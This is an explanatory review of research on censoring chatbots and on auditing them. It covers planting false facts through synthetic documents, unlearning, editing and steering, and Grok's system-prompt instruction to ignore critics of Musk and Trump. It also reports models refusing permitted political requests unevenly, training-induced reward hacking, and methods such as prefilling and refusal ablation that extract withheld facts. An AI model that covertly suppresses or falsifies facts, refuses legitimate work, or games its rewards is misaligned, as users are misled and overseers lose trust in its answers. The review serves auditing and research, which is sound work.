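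The falsehoods that failed mostly contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted fairly well how deeply the claim would take hold. A thoroughly documented massacre should therefore be harder to rewrite than a local shooting that appears in a few newspapers. Events after the knowledge cutoff are the easiest to rewrite, since nothing in the weights contradicts the false version. A government that controlled a model's updates could supply its account of a new massacre before the model learned any other.

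In tests of models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models accepted the claims at least as readily as smaller ones. That matters for the most widely used chatbots, although Slocum and colleagues caution that more capable models may behave differently. They also tested each claim separately and did not try to implant a large, interconnected set of beliefs. The Kansas vote is one recent event with a simple outcome, and far fewer documents depend on it than on a revolution or a war.

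*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* also offers some evidence on how a false claim affects a model's related beliefs. It tests, for example, whether a model trained on the claim that there is a new planet becomes more likely to predict new astronomy textbooks. In a model with 3 billion weights, training changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. In one with 8 billion weights, it changed unrelated beliefs less but did not always update the related ones. A censor rewriting a historical episode would need wide changes to beliefs about the episode and none to other beliefs, which neither model showed.

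Training on false documents can also make a model bring up their subject unprompted. In tests, Slocum and colleagues greatly reduced this by mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the false documents with a special prefix. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that models trained this way also lost much of their ability to tell real people and places from invented ones, even though their scores on general tests hardly changed.

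Sutradhar and Roger also tried to avoid a new training run for every claim. They trained one 8-billion-weight model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat the prompt's contents as its own knowledge. After training on 10,000 facts, it answered 86% of simple questions in line with new false facts without mentioning the prompt, compared with 9% for the original model. It abandoned the false fact when challenged more often than a model trained on documents about that fact alone. An operator with such a model could still rewrite its account of Kessary by changing one line in the system prompt.

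### Changing a viewpoint

To edit a single fact, the editor supplies a new answer, and the tester checks whether the model gives it. But a question like "Was the government right to send soldiers to Kessary?" has many defensible answers, and a model can favour the government without stating anything false, for example by describing the strikers' violence at length and mentioning the deaths only briefly. To detect a change in viewpoint, a tester has to compare the model's answers to many questions before and after the edit and decide what counts as a shift.

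Fine-tuning can produce such shifts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on conversations in which people state liberal or conservative beliefs. The models' answers shifted most on questions close to the training conversations and less on more distant ones, but the training still affected a separate task that measures gender bias. A censor who trained a model to defend the Kessary operation could therefore expect it to sound more sympathetic to that government's other decisions, with a weaker effect on less closely related ones.

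Editing a single statement can have wider effects than intended, as happened when researchers inserted a sexist sentence into Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues review another experiment, in which researchers used ROME to insert an unethical answer on one topic. The model then gave more unethical answers on other topics.

Training a model on documents that discuss a behaviour can change how often the model does it, even if the documents contain no examples. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which they present as preliminary work. They trained models on texts that discuss whether Claude exploits flaws in how a task is scored, and the models then did so more or less often, depending on the texts. If the result carries over to politics, training a chatbot on articles that describe it as respectful of the authorities might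 make it more respectful of them.

How far the training generalizes seems to depend on what it teaches. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A censor who trains a model only on a list of approved answers might similarly find that it repeats them but otherwise answers as before. But these experiments concerned ethical conduct, and training on political opinions may generalize differently.

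Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activity while it writes, to push that activity in a chosen direction. Slocum and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between a model trained on false documents and the original model, then added more of that difference to the trained model. The trained model then responded to unrelated prompts with text resembling the false documents. This shows that steering can push a model towards a subject, but not that it can give the model a consistent opinion. Slocum and colleagues did not test value judgements with steering or any other method.

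### When the chatbot can search or reason

A chatbot that searches the web or reasons at length might discover that its account of Kessary is wrong. Reasoning seems to expose simple edits. In Gao and colleagues' tests, edits made with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit worked especially poorly on multi-step questions when the model wrote out its reasoning.

Reasoning did much less against synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, on six false claims. They told it to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, but this had almost no effect on its answers. It switched between the false and the true version midway in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about baking, it noted that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still settled on the false figure of 450°F. The researchers suspect that training in reasoning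 gives models little practice in questioning what they already know. Newer models can reason for much longer, so the result may not hold for them.

Search results do more to undermine the false account. In another test, the researchers made it appear that the trained model had searched the web and found a full description of the true facts, and it then gave the false answer much less often. But the original, unedited model often adopted the falsehood when given a search result supporting it. For most kinds of claim, false search results misled the original model about as much as true ones corrected the trained model.

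Search therefore protects users only if the censor doesn't control the results. A chatbot's operator can filter them, and users would be unlikely to notice the missing pages. Chatbots also answer many questions without searching, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home may not have connected a search tool to it. A service that searches only when its model is uncertain might not search for Kessary, because training on the false documents has made the model confident about the fire.

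In these tests, the model received one complete and authoritative account at a time. A real search about a disputed event returns fragments that disagree, and an assistant working on a long task may encounter dozens. Wang and colleagues say they have not thoroughly tested whether false beliefs survive such extended use, and they expect that a model that regularly sees outside information may gradually correct those beliefs.

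## How chatbots are censored in practice

Laboratory experiments show that a developer could give a model a false account of an event. But the political censorship that researchers have documented in chatbots in public use mostly uses simpler methods: selecting training data, training the model to refuse or to recite an official position, writing instructions into the system prompt, and filtering questions and answers. Most of the evidence comes from China, where the law requires companies to restrict what their chatbots say.

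### China's rules and their enforcement

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Because the wording is vague, companies have to work out for themselves what the authorities will object to.

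Pan and Xu write that if a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass the security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They add that providers must ensure that their training data is lawful and prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. Under these rules, companies are therefore already expected to change their models' weights for political reasons, but they can choose the technique.

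According to the CAC, 238 services completed the filing in 2024. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams audit models for a high rate of "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions. The CAC also ran an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025. It reported publicly that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set rules for collecting web pages, and that two other companies had improved the software that recognises and blocks sensitive content. These are changes to training data and filters rather than edits to a finished model.

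A more detailed national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect that November. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete to release new models so quickly.

### Refusals and false answers

To find out whether Chinese models censor more than others, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They tested seven of the models in 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. The questions covered events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects whose Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. They usually asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

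When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, which lacked the key parts of the correct answer. These made up about 22% of DeepSeek's answers. BaiChuan and ChatGLM each had about 8%, within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%.

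Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information identified him as an activist. Another model answered a question about internet censorship by praising the government's efforts to keep the internet clean, without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Other answers were invented, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

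A crude knowledge edit could produce a false biography like this, though a careful censor would probably have chosen a more believable life story. Too little training data about Liu could also be the cause. Pan and Xu acknowledge that models produce false answers when their training data is sparse, and their test cannot distinguish this from deliberate editing.

Pan and Xu also tested other explanations for the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models may have learned from different text, since decades of censorship have left little about protests on the Chinese web. If so, the same model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Chinese companies may also have different customers or weaker technology. Their models should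 then also do badly on harmless questions, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions. Of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least often. It was the only one released before the rules took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate.

The test with harmless questions does less to rule out training data as the cause than to rule out customers or technology. Censors remove sensitive pages from the web and leave the harmless ones, so a model trained on what remains would show the same pattern. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not prove that the regulations caused the censorship. Still, compliance with the regulations is the most plausible explanation for the refusals, because a model that had never read about a protest would be more likely to guess than to refuse.

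Pan and Xu used the models through APIs, so their results don't show whether a particular refusal came from the weights or from a filter.

### Filters around the model

Ablove and colleagues could identify many of the filters because they recorded the data passing between each chatbot and the user's browser. They asked 80 questions five times each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The table shows how many of these 240 versions each service blocked at least once, and the stage at which it blocked most often.

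| Service | Versions blocked at least once | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 186 | Answer |
| Kimi | 117 | Answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Answer |
| Qwen | 62 | Question |
| Doubao | 14 | Question |

When asked "Who is the leader of China?" in one test, Qwen displayed only a warning about inappropriate content. But the recorded data showed that the model had correctly named Xi Jinping before a filter outside the model hid the answer from the user.

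Filters on questions worked consistently, and four of the five services blocked the same questions in all five runs. Filters on answers were much less predictable, because the model words its answer differently each time. Counting each service and language separately, they blocked the answers to 349 questions at least once, but only 29 of these in every run.

Search results can also favour some sources without blocking anything. Baidu's chatbot returned links to Baidu's own site 45% of the time, and 22% of Doubao's results came from a news platform owned by its parent company, ByteDance. The reason may well be commercial, but a user who relies on these sources mostly sees pages from companies that must obey the censors.

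Ablove and colleagues also noticed a few answers that the models themselves seemed to have slanted. They asked Qwen in Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister. In one of five runs, it denied that he had been dismissed and described a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, it cited reports that he was removed over his personal conduct. They consider training a model to answer this way ideal for the Chinese government, because the false account looks like any other answer, but still too unreliable to meet the legal requirements without filters.

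### Censorship in the weights

DeepSeek's R1 is a clear case of censorship in the weights. *R1dacted* reports that the published model still censored its answers when run without DeepSeek's filters. The researchers began with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, then collected or generated English questions on the same subjects. They discarded any question that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe, and kept the roughly 10,030 that R1 censored.

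That number does not measure how often R1 censors, because the researchers chose the questions for being censored. They had to discard unsafe questions, though. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an older set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, and many of those prompts asked for something harmful. Counting every refusal as political would therefore have overestimated the censorship.

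R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step on all the censored questions. It answered 97.3% of them with a stock statement favourable to China and refused the other 2.7%. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China's "sacred territory" since ancient times. The researchers suspect that choices DeepSeek made during training caused this behaviour, but no one can tell from the answers alone which method the company used.

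In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers to find less obvious omissions. Through DeepSeek's API, they asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from censored articles. For 12 topics (1.9%), they got an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11%), the reasoning discussed the topic but the final answer contained none of the words in the topic's name. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

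Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. Words often missing from R1's answers included "government", "leader", "objective" and "transparency". On general topics, R1 used words such as "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did. The researchers see a trace of propaganda in this because the words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. However, these words are also common in ordinary business writing.

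Counting words is a crude way to detect censorship, since an answer can discuss a topic without naming it. The comparison with V3 has another weakness, because the same company trained V3 and R1 and may have censored both. But when R1's reasoning contains a fact that its answer omits, the fact has only been suppressed, not removed from the model. Other researchers have also recovered suppressed facts from Qwen and DeepSeek models by questioning them.

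### Models that treat governments differently

American models also restrict political speech unevenly, as the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) details. In March 2026 the board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It sent its prompts in English from Australia through cloud services and switched off the services' optional filters, so the results mainly reflect the models themselves. Half the prompts concerned countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and half concerned countries that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

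When the board asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16% respectively, and Llama 4 Maverick 30% and 0%, while Grok 4 Fast wrote everything the board asked for. When the board asked for an opinion, the models refused 41% of requests for both groups.

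Claude Sonnet wrote every flyer the board requested against Donald Trump and King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the crown prince of Saudi Arabia. It sometimes answered that it could not make such a flyer about any political leader, although it made them about Trump and Charles. The board warns that a model's explanation for refusing is not reliable evidence of the real cause.

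The study doesn't show that any company meant to protect these governments, and some of its results suggest an unintended effect. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but often because of the danger to the protester.

The results for Taiwan fit the theory that companies were protecting governments especially poorly. Taiwan has robust protections for free speech, but the models refused requests about it more often than requests about any other permissive place. Claude Sonnet refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. A company that wanted to please Beijing would have little reason to shield Taiwan's president from criticism. Training the models to be cautious may have unintentionally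 taught them to treat any politics connected with China as risky, though the study can't rule out a deliberate rule in a particular model.

### Bias inherited from state media

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how a government can influence a model it doesn't control. They collected about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and searched for matching passages in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most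 of them by excluding those sites.

To measure the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese news and ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

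Answers from commercial models fit this explanation. On the project's website, Waight and colleagues report that nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. In 75.3% of comparisons, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China. ABC News reports that when asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said that this depends on the definition.

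Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 countries. Models answering in a country's national language favoured its government more if the country had less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and they acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive alone. They believe the influence has so far been unintentional.

A company that covertly censored its model by training it on a few thousand state articles could claim that the model inherited the resulting bias from the web.

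### Grok and the system prompt

The best-known American cases concern Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a specific political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

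The February instruction fits the description of covert censorship, though according to xAI an insider was responsible, not the company. The May change mainly added a topic rather than hiding one. Users noticed both quickly.

In June 2025 Musk announced that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain the model on the result, which would change its weights. Users of the retrained model would not know which statements the company had treated as errors. The announcement is not evidence that xAI carried out the plan.

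Someone may also have adapted the America.gov chatbot to a government's line, though the cause of its refusals remains unclear.

### Whether censors need to edit models

None of these studies or cases documents a political use of unlearning or knowledge editing in a deployed model, although none of the studies was designed to find one. Censors may not need these techniques. A company can add a name to a filter the morning a scandal breaks and remove it a week later, without a training run or any risk to the model's other abilities. Filters on questions are also reliable, whereas Qwen gave its revised account of Qin Gang's dismissal in only one run out of five. A regulator who audits chatbots for a high rate of acceptable answers will care about that difference. A company whose chatbot searches the web also needs filters even if it edits the model's weights.

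However, filters and prompts are easier to notice, so the known cases may not be representative. Researchers found the filters through error messages and answers that vanished from the screen, and users found Grok's instructions by asking for them. Pan and Xu identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", and *R1dacted* kept only questions that produced a refusal or a stock statement, so neither method would have found a fluent, believable falsehood about a provincial official. Pan and Xu's accuracy check could have caught one if it concerned one of their 145 questions, but they could not have distinguished it from an ordinary mistake.

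This argument shows that the known cases can't rule out covert edits, but it is not evidence that any exist. It is also stronger for some censors than for others. A Chinese company that obeys published rules has little reason to hide that it censors, and visible refusals may even reassure the officials who audit it. Most of the documented cases come from such companies. A company that has promised its users neutral answers would lose much more if they discovered a political filter, so it has a stronger reason to change the weights instead.

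A company that publishes its model's weights has another reason to build censorship into them, since its filters are not part of the release. DeepSeek released R1 with this kind of censorship, but it was easy to recognise because the model gave stock answers and skipped its usual reasoning.

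## Finding missing knowledge by questioning a model

DeepSeek R1's stock answers revealed its censorship. A model that responds that it has no information about a massacre, or gets the facts wrong, is much harder to interpret, because uncensored models also have gaps and make mistakes. An outsider with black-box access has to find the missing fact among everything people might ask about, then work out from the answers alone why it is missing.

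### Three explanations for a missing fact

Suppose a model can't answer a question about how the dockworkers died in the invented Kessary shooting. It may never have learned about the shooting, because few documents in its training data mention it. The developer may have trained it to withhold the facts, which would then still be in the weights, or someone may have removed them. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli use a multilingual benchmark in which testers must distinguish facts a model retains, has forgotten or never learned. Unlike a benchmark's designers, an auditor of a public chatbot doesn't know which facts belong in which group, and has to compare the suspicious answer with something else.

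| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the model | Something changed the model's handling of the subject | New training data, or damage from an unrelated update |
| A similar model from another developer | A model of this size can learn the fact from available text | Different training data |
| The same model in another language | The fact is in the weights, but the model states it only in some languages | The model learned the fact in one language and doesn't carry it over to others |
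| Equally obscure control facts | Obscurity alone doesn't explain the gap | Censors deleted the relevant web pages before training |

A detailed correct answer in any language shows that nobody has removed the fact. The false accounts that Slocum and colleagues taught to Llama 3.3 appeared in every language they tested. Comparing a model with an earlier version or a competitor's model can't show whether it is withholding a fact or has had it removed. Finding no difference doesn't rule out censorship either, since a government may also have censored the models used for comparison.

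Control facts help rule out chance. Suppose an auditor finds 50 other local strikes and shootings with about as much web coverage as Kessary, and the model describes 45 of them correctly. It would miss a similar event about one time in ten, so its failure on Kessary alone is weak evidence of deliberate removal. If it also fails on three other episodes that embarrass the same government, the probability of four misses by chance is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, provided that the misses are independent. Asking four questions about Kessary would be less convincing, because a model whose training data omitted the shooting would fail all four.

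Even four misses don't show that anyone altered the model. If censors had deleted most pages about those episodes before the developer collected its data, the model would have the same gaps. The auditor therefore has to choose controls that appear in the training data about as often as those episodes do. Outsiders can estimate these frequencies from public collections such as Common Crawl.

### Deciding what to ask

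Suppose a censor has removed 5 facts out of 100,000, and an auditor has one question for each fact. If the auditor asks 1,000 of these questions at random, each removed fact has a 1% chance of coming up. The probability of touching at least one is about

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049,

or 5%. An even chance takes about 13,000 questions, and a 95% chance takes about 45,000. The auditor also has to recognise the removed fact when it comes up. If the model gets 20% of ordinary questions wrong, 1,000 questions produce about 200 errors, and usually none of them has anything to do with the censor.

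A list of likely targets makes the search manageable. If all five facts are on a list of 500 subjects that a government would like to hide, 500 questions cover them. Researchers who studied Chinese models made such lists from deleted articles, blocked Wikipedia pages and human rights reports. An auditor who suspects a company might start with lawsuits against it. But a list includes only what somebody thought of, so if an official gets a developer to remove from a model a bribery allegation that appeared in two local newspapers, the auditor will probably miss it.

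An auditor can also choose each question based on the previous answers. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) do this in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*. They take a pool of names and a set of question templates from ordinary questions that the model should still answer. Their program tries combinations of names and templates, updates its estimates of how suspicious each name is and how informative each template is, and uses most of its remaining questions on the most promising combinations. It needs only the text of the model's answers. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it identified the forgotten names every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. It needed up to 99.7% fewer queries than trying every combination.

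The program looks for refusals and statements of ignorance, which the unlearning methods in these tests tend to produce. Unlearning sometimes made the search harder by causing refusals beyond the facts it targeted. For instance, a model that had unlearned a link between two companies might also refuse questions about one of them and a third company. The bigger limitation is that the program has no refusal to follow when a model fluently describes a warehouse fire at Kessary.

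### Letting the model suggest the subjects

A model that withholds information may be able to list what it withholds. In *Auditing AI Bias*, Rager and Bau (January 2025) used prefilling on DeepSeek R1. Prefilling means writing the first words of a model's response and letting the model continue. They began R1's reasoning with words introducing a list of subjects to avoid, and the model continued in English with items such as the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and Taiwanese independence. In Chinese, it produced broader categories, such as misconduct by the Communist Party. They cautioned that they did not fully understand how such lists relate to the model's actual behaviour. A model can also make up a plausible list of forbidden subjects.

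The Iterated Prefill Crawler, described in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), also checks whether the model refuses the topics it lists. The crawler starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and uses prefilling to get a list from the model. It keeps the first ten items and discards duplicates, then has the model write six requests about each remaining item and tests them. If the model refuses at least half, the item counts as refused and becomes a starting point for further lists of related topics, much as a web crawler follows links from page to page.

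To measure how much the crawler misses, Rager and colleagues used Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published its safety training data, which cover 36 kinds of request the model should refuse. The paper's abstract reports that the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, though the breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model directly what it refuses revealed 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler had only a small advantage on this model.

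The advantage was much clearer on a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1, which DeepSeek made by further training Meta's Llama 3.3. The crawler found refusals concerning Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system, none of which came up when the researchers simply asked the model. The original Llama 3.3 answered requests on these subjects, which is good evidence that the refusals came from DeepSeek's further training.

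The crawler also found censorship that the search company Perplexity had missed in its own model. Perplexity had retrained R1 to remove the censorship, and its tests on a fixed set of questions found none. The 70-billion-weight version that Rager and colleagues tested refused none of the Chinese political subjects at full precision, but it refused ten groups of them when the researchers stored its weights as 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the 8-bit version, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. An audit of one version of a model can therefore be wrong about the version that people use, even if nobody intends to deceive the auditor.

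The crawler cannot find confident falsehoods, because it discards any subject on which the model complies with most requests. A model with a false account of Kessary would write all six texts about the fire, so the crawler would discard the subject. Rager and colleagues add that it finds only refusals that the model can put into words, and that it can't tell deliberate training from an accidental side effect. The crawler also depends on prefilling, which OpenAI, Google and xAI did not offer at the time.

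### Getting a model to state what it withholds

Once an auditor has found a suspicious topic, they can use elicitation to test whether the facts are still in the model's weights. Most techniques put the model in a different situation from the one in which its developer trained it to withhold those facts. For example, a model that has learned to give the official line when a user asks a question may not do so when continuing a document. Other techniques encourage the model to be honest in general, or interfere with the internal activity that leads to a refusal.

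Casademunt and colleagues compared these approaches on two Qwen3 models, with 32 and 8 billion weights. They had another model write 960 questions on 12 subjects that China censors, including the Great Leap Forward, Liu Xiaobo and Xinjiang. The larger Qwen model answered each question five times, and they kept the 100 questions whose answers scored lowest on an automatic accuracy check. They used ten of these to adjust the techniques and 90 to test them. For each test question, they collected facts that an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, stated in at least 3 of 20 answers, and had a third model check them. This gave them over 1,500 facts.

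They then asked each test question ten times with each technique. The table counts a fact as recovered if the ten answers stated it more often than they contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. All figures are percentages of the facts.

| Technique | Recovered, 32B | Contradicted, 32B | Recovered, 8B | Contradicted, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
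| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Beginning the model's answer for it | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Continuing a plain document instead of a chat | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Sixteen earlier questions with true answers | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Further training on honest answers | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
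| Weakening refusal in the weights | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| *GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison* | 97.8 | 0.8 | 97.8 | 0.8 |

Further training had the largest effect, raising the share of recovered facts in the smaller model from 26% to 73%. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the model's own weights. This precaution matters because some tests of unlearned models introduce substantial new information, as Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. If an auditor trains a model on newspaper reports about Kessary and the model then mentions the shooting, the auditor can't tell whether the original weights contained that fact.

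Several techniques seem to work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Sixteen examples of ordinary conversation unrelated to truthfulness helped, and so did further training on an ordinary set of instructions. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the censorship training may lose its effect once a conversation gets longer.

The two most effective techniques that need neither training nor access to a model's internals also worked on much larger models. Giving the models sixteen examples raised the share of recovered facts from 26% to 92% in DeepSeek R1, from 41% to 87% in MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40% to 67% in Qwen3.5. Having them continue a plain document raised it to 87%, 92% and 81%, respectively. The R1 results come from the May 2025 release of R1 itself. Casademunt and colleagues left out the 70-billion-weight version that Rager and colleagues crawled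 because it gave false answers far less often. Models with nearly the same name may therefore be censored differently.

No technique eliminated false statements. DeepSeek R1 came closest when continuing a plain document, but 5.6% of its answers still contradicted at least one fact, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Even with the best technique, the smaller Qwen model contradicted a fifth of the facts more often than it stated them. An auditor who already knows the truth can ignore the false answers, but one trying to find out what happened in Kessary has ten conflicting answers, and the most common version may be the censor's.

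The model can help sort truthful answers from untruthful ones. Casademunt and colleagues showed the larger Qwen model its own answers as though another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. It flagged 81% of the untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8% of the truthful ones. Its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of answer, was 86%, not far below GPT-4.1 mini's 92% on the same task. The smaller model reached 83%, but it wrongly flagged 29% of the truthful answers.

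Asking the model to admit inaccurate answers worked less well. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it labeled 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones as inaccurate. With white-box access, an auditor can instead train a simple classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on the model's internal activity. The classifier, trained on unrelated statements, reached 71% on the larger model and 83% on the smaller one.

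These conditions favour elicitation. The researchers preferred questions that Qwen sometimes answered truthfully, so the facts were evidently accessible. The models' ability to judge their own answers also depends on intact knowledge of the truth. A model trained on thousands of documents about a false event, like those of Slocum and colleagues, might well rate the false version as accurate.

### Restoring suppressed reasoning

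Models derived from R1 also skip their written reasoning on censored subjects. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, measured this in three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, the models skipped their reasoning 60% to 75% of the time, compared with about 5% or less on harmful and harmless prompts. The 7-billion-weight model skipped it on 75% of the sensitive prompts but refused only 32% of them. An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore have missed many answers given without reasoning, which often followed the Chinese government's position.

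Skipped reasoning is a useful warning sign of censorship, but it doesn't prove it. In a balanced set of 300 responses from the 70-billion-weight R1, Rager and colleagues found that the model skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals. But only 60% of the responses without reasoning were refusals, and some of the others were short answers to harmless questions. When they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

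Cyberey and Evans then tried to restore the reasoning. They compared the model's internal activity on prompts where it was likely to skip its reasoning and on prompts where it was likely to reason, and calculated the direction in which the two differed. Steering the 7-billion-weight model away from skipping made it reason again. It could then list reasons why the Tiananmen protests are taboo in China, including political suppression, so it already had this knowledge before the steering.

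Their Taiwan example is harder to interpret. Without steering, the model stated that Taiwan is part of China. With moderate steering it acknowledged that the question is complicated, and with stronger steering it called Taiwan an independent nation. The experiment doesn't show which, if any, of these answers is the model's uncensored view. When steering brings out a date or a name, the auditor can check it against other sources, but a judgement that changes with the strength of the steering may come from the steering itself.

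### Recognising an unlearned model

Elicitation tests one subject at a time. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a tester could detect unlearning without knowing the subject. They made unlearned versions of several models with RMU and NPO, and put the same questions to the original and unlearned versions. They then trained a small classifier to tell the versions apart, either from the text of their answers or from the models' internal activity just before they choose each word. The unlearning targeted knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, but they could detect it with over 90% accuracy even on unrelated academic questions and everyday requests.

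That figure doesn't hold for every combination of model, method and evidence. NPO was easy to detect from text alone. According to the summary site Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, the classifier reached 99% to 100% on Zephyr-7B in every setting, because NPO damages a model's writing in general. RMU makes a narrower change. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, which collects the published scores, lists these accuracies for detecting RMU from answers to unrelated academic questions:

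| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7% |

The last score is close to the 50% that guessing would give. Chen and colleagues found that unlearning is generally easier to detect in larger models, which would help in checking the most widely used chatbots if the trend continues.

White-box access made up for most of the weakness. Papernotes reports that accuracy for RMU was generally over 90% when the classifier used internal activity. Chen and colleagues traced the difference between the original and the unlearned model by finding the directions along which the models' internal activity varies most. The shift was visible in the final layer after NPO, but after RMU it sometimes appeared only in earlier layers.

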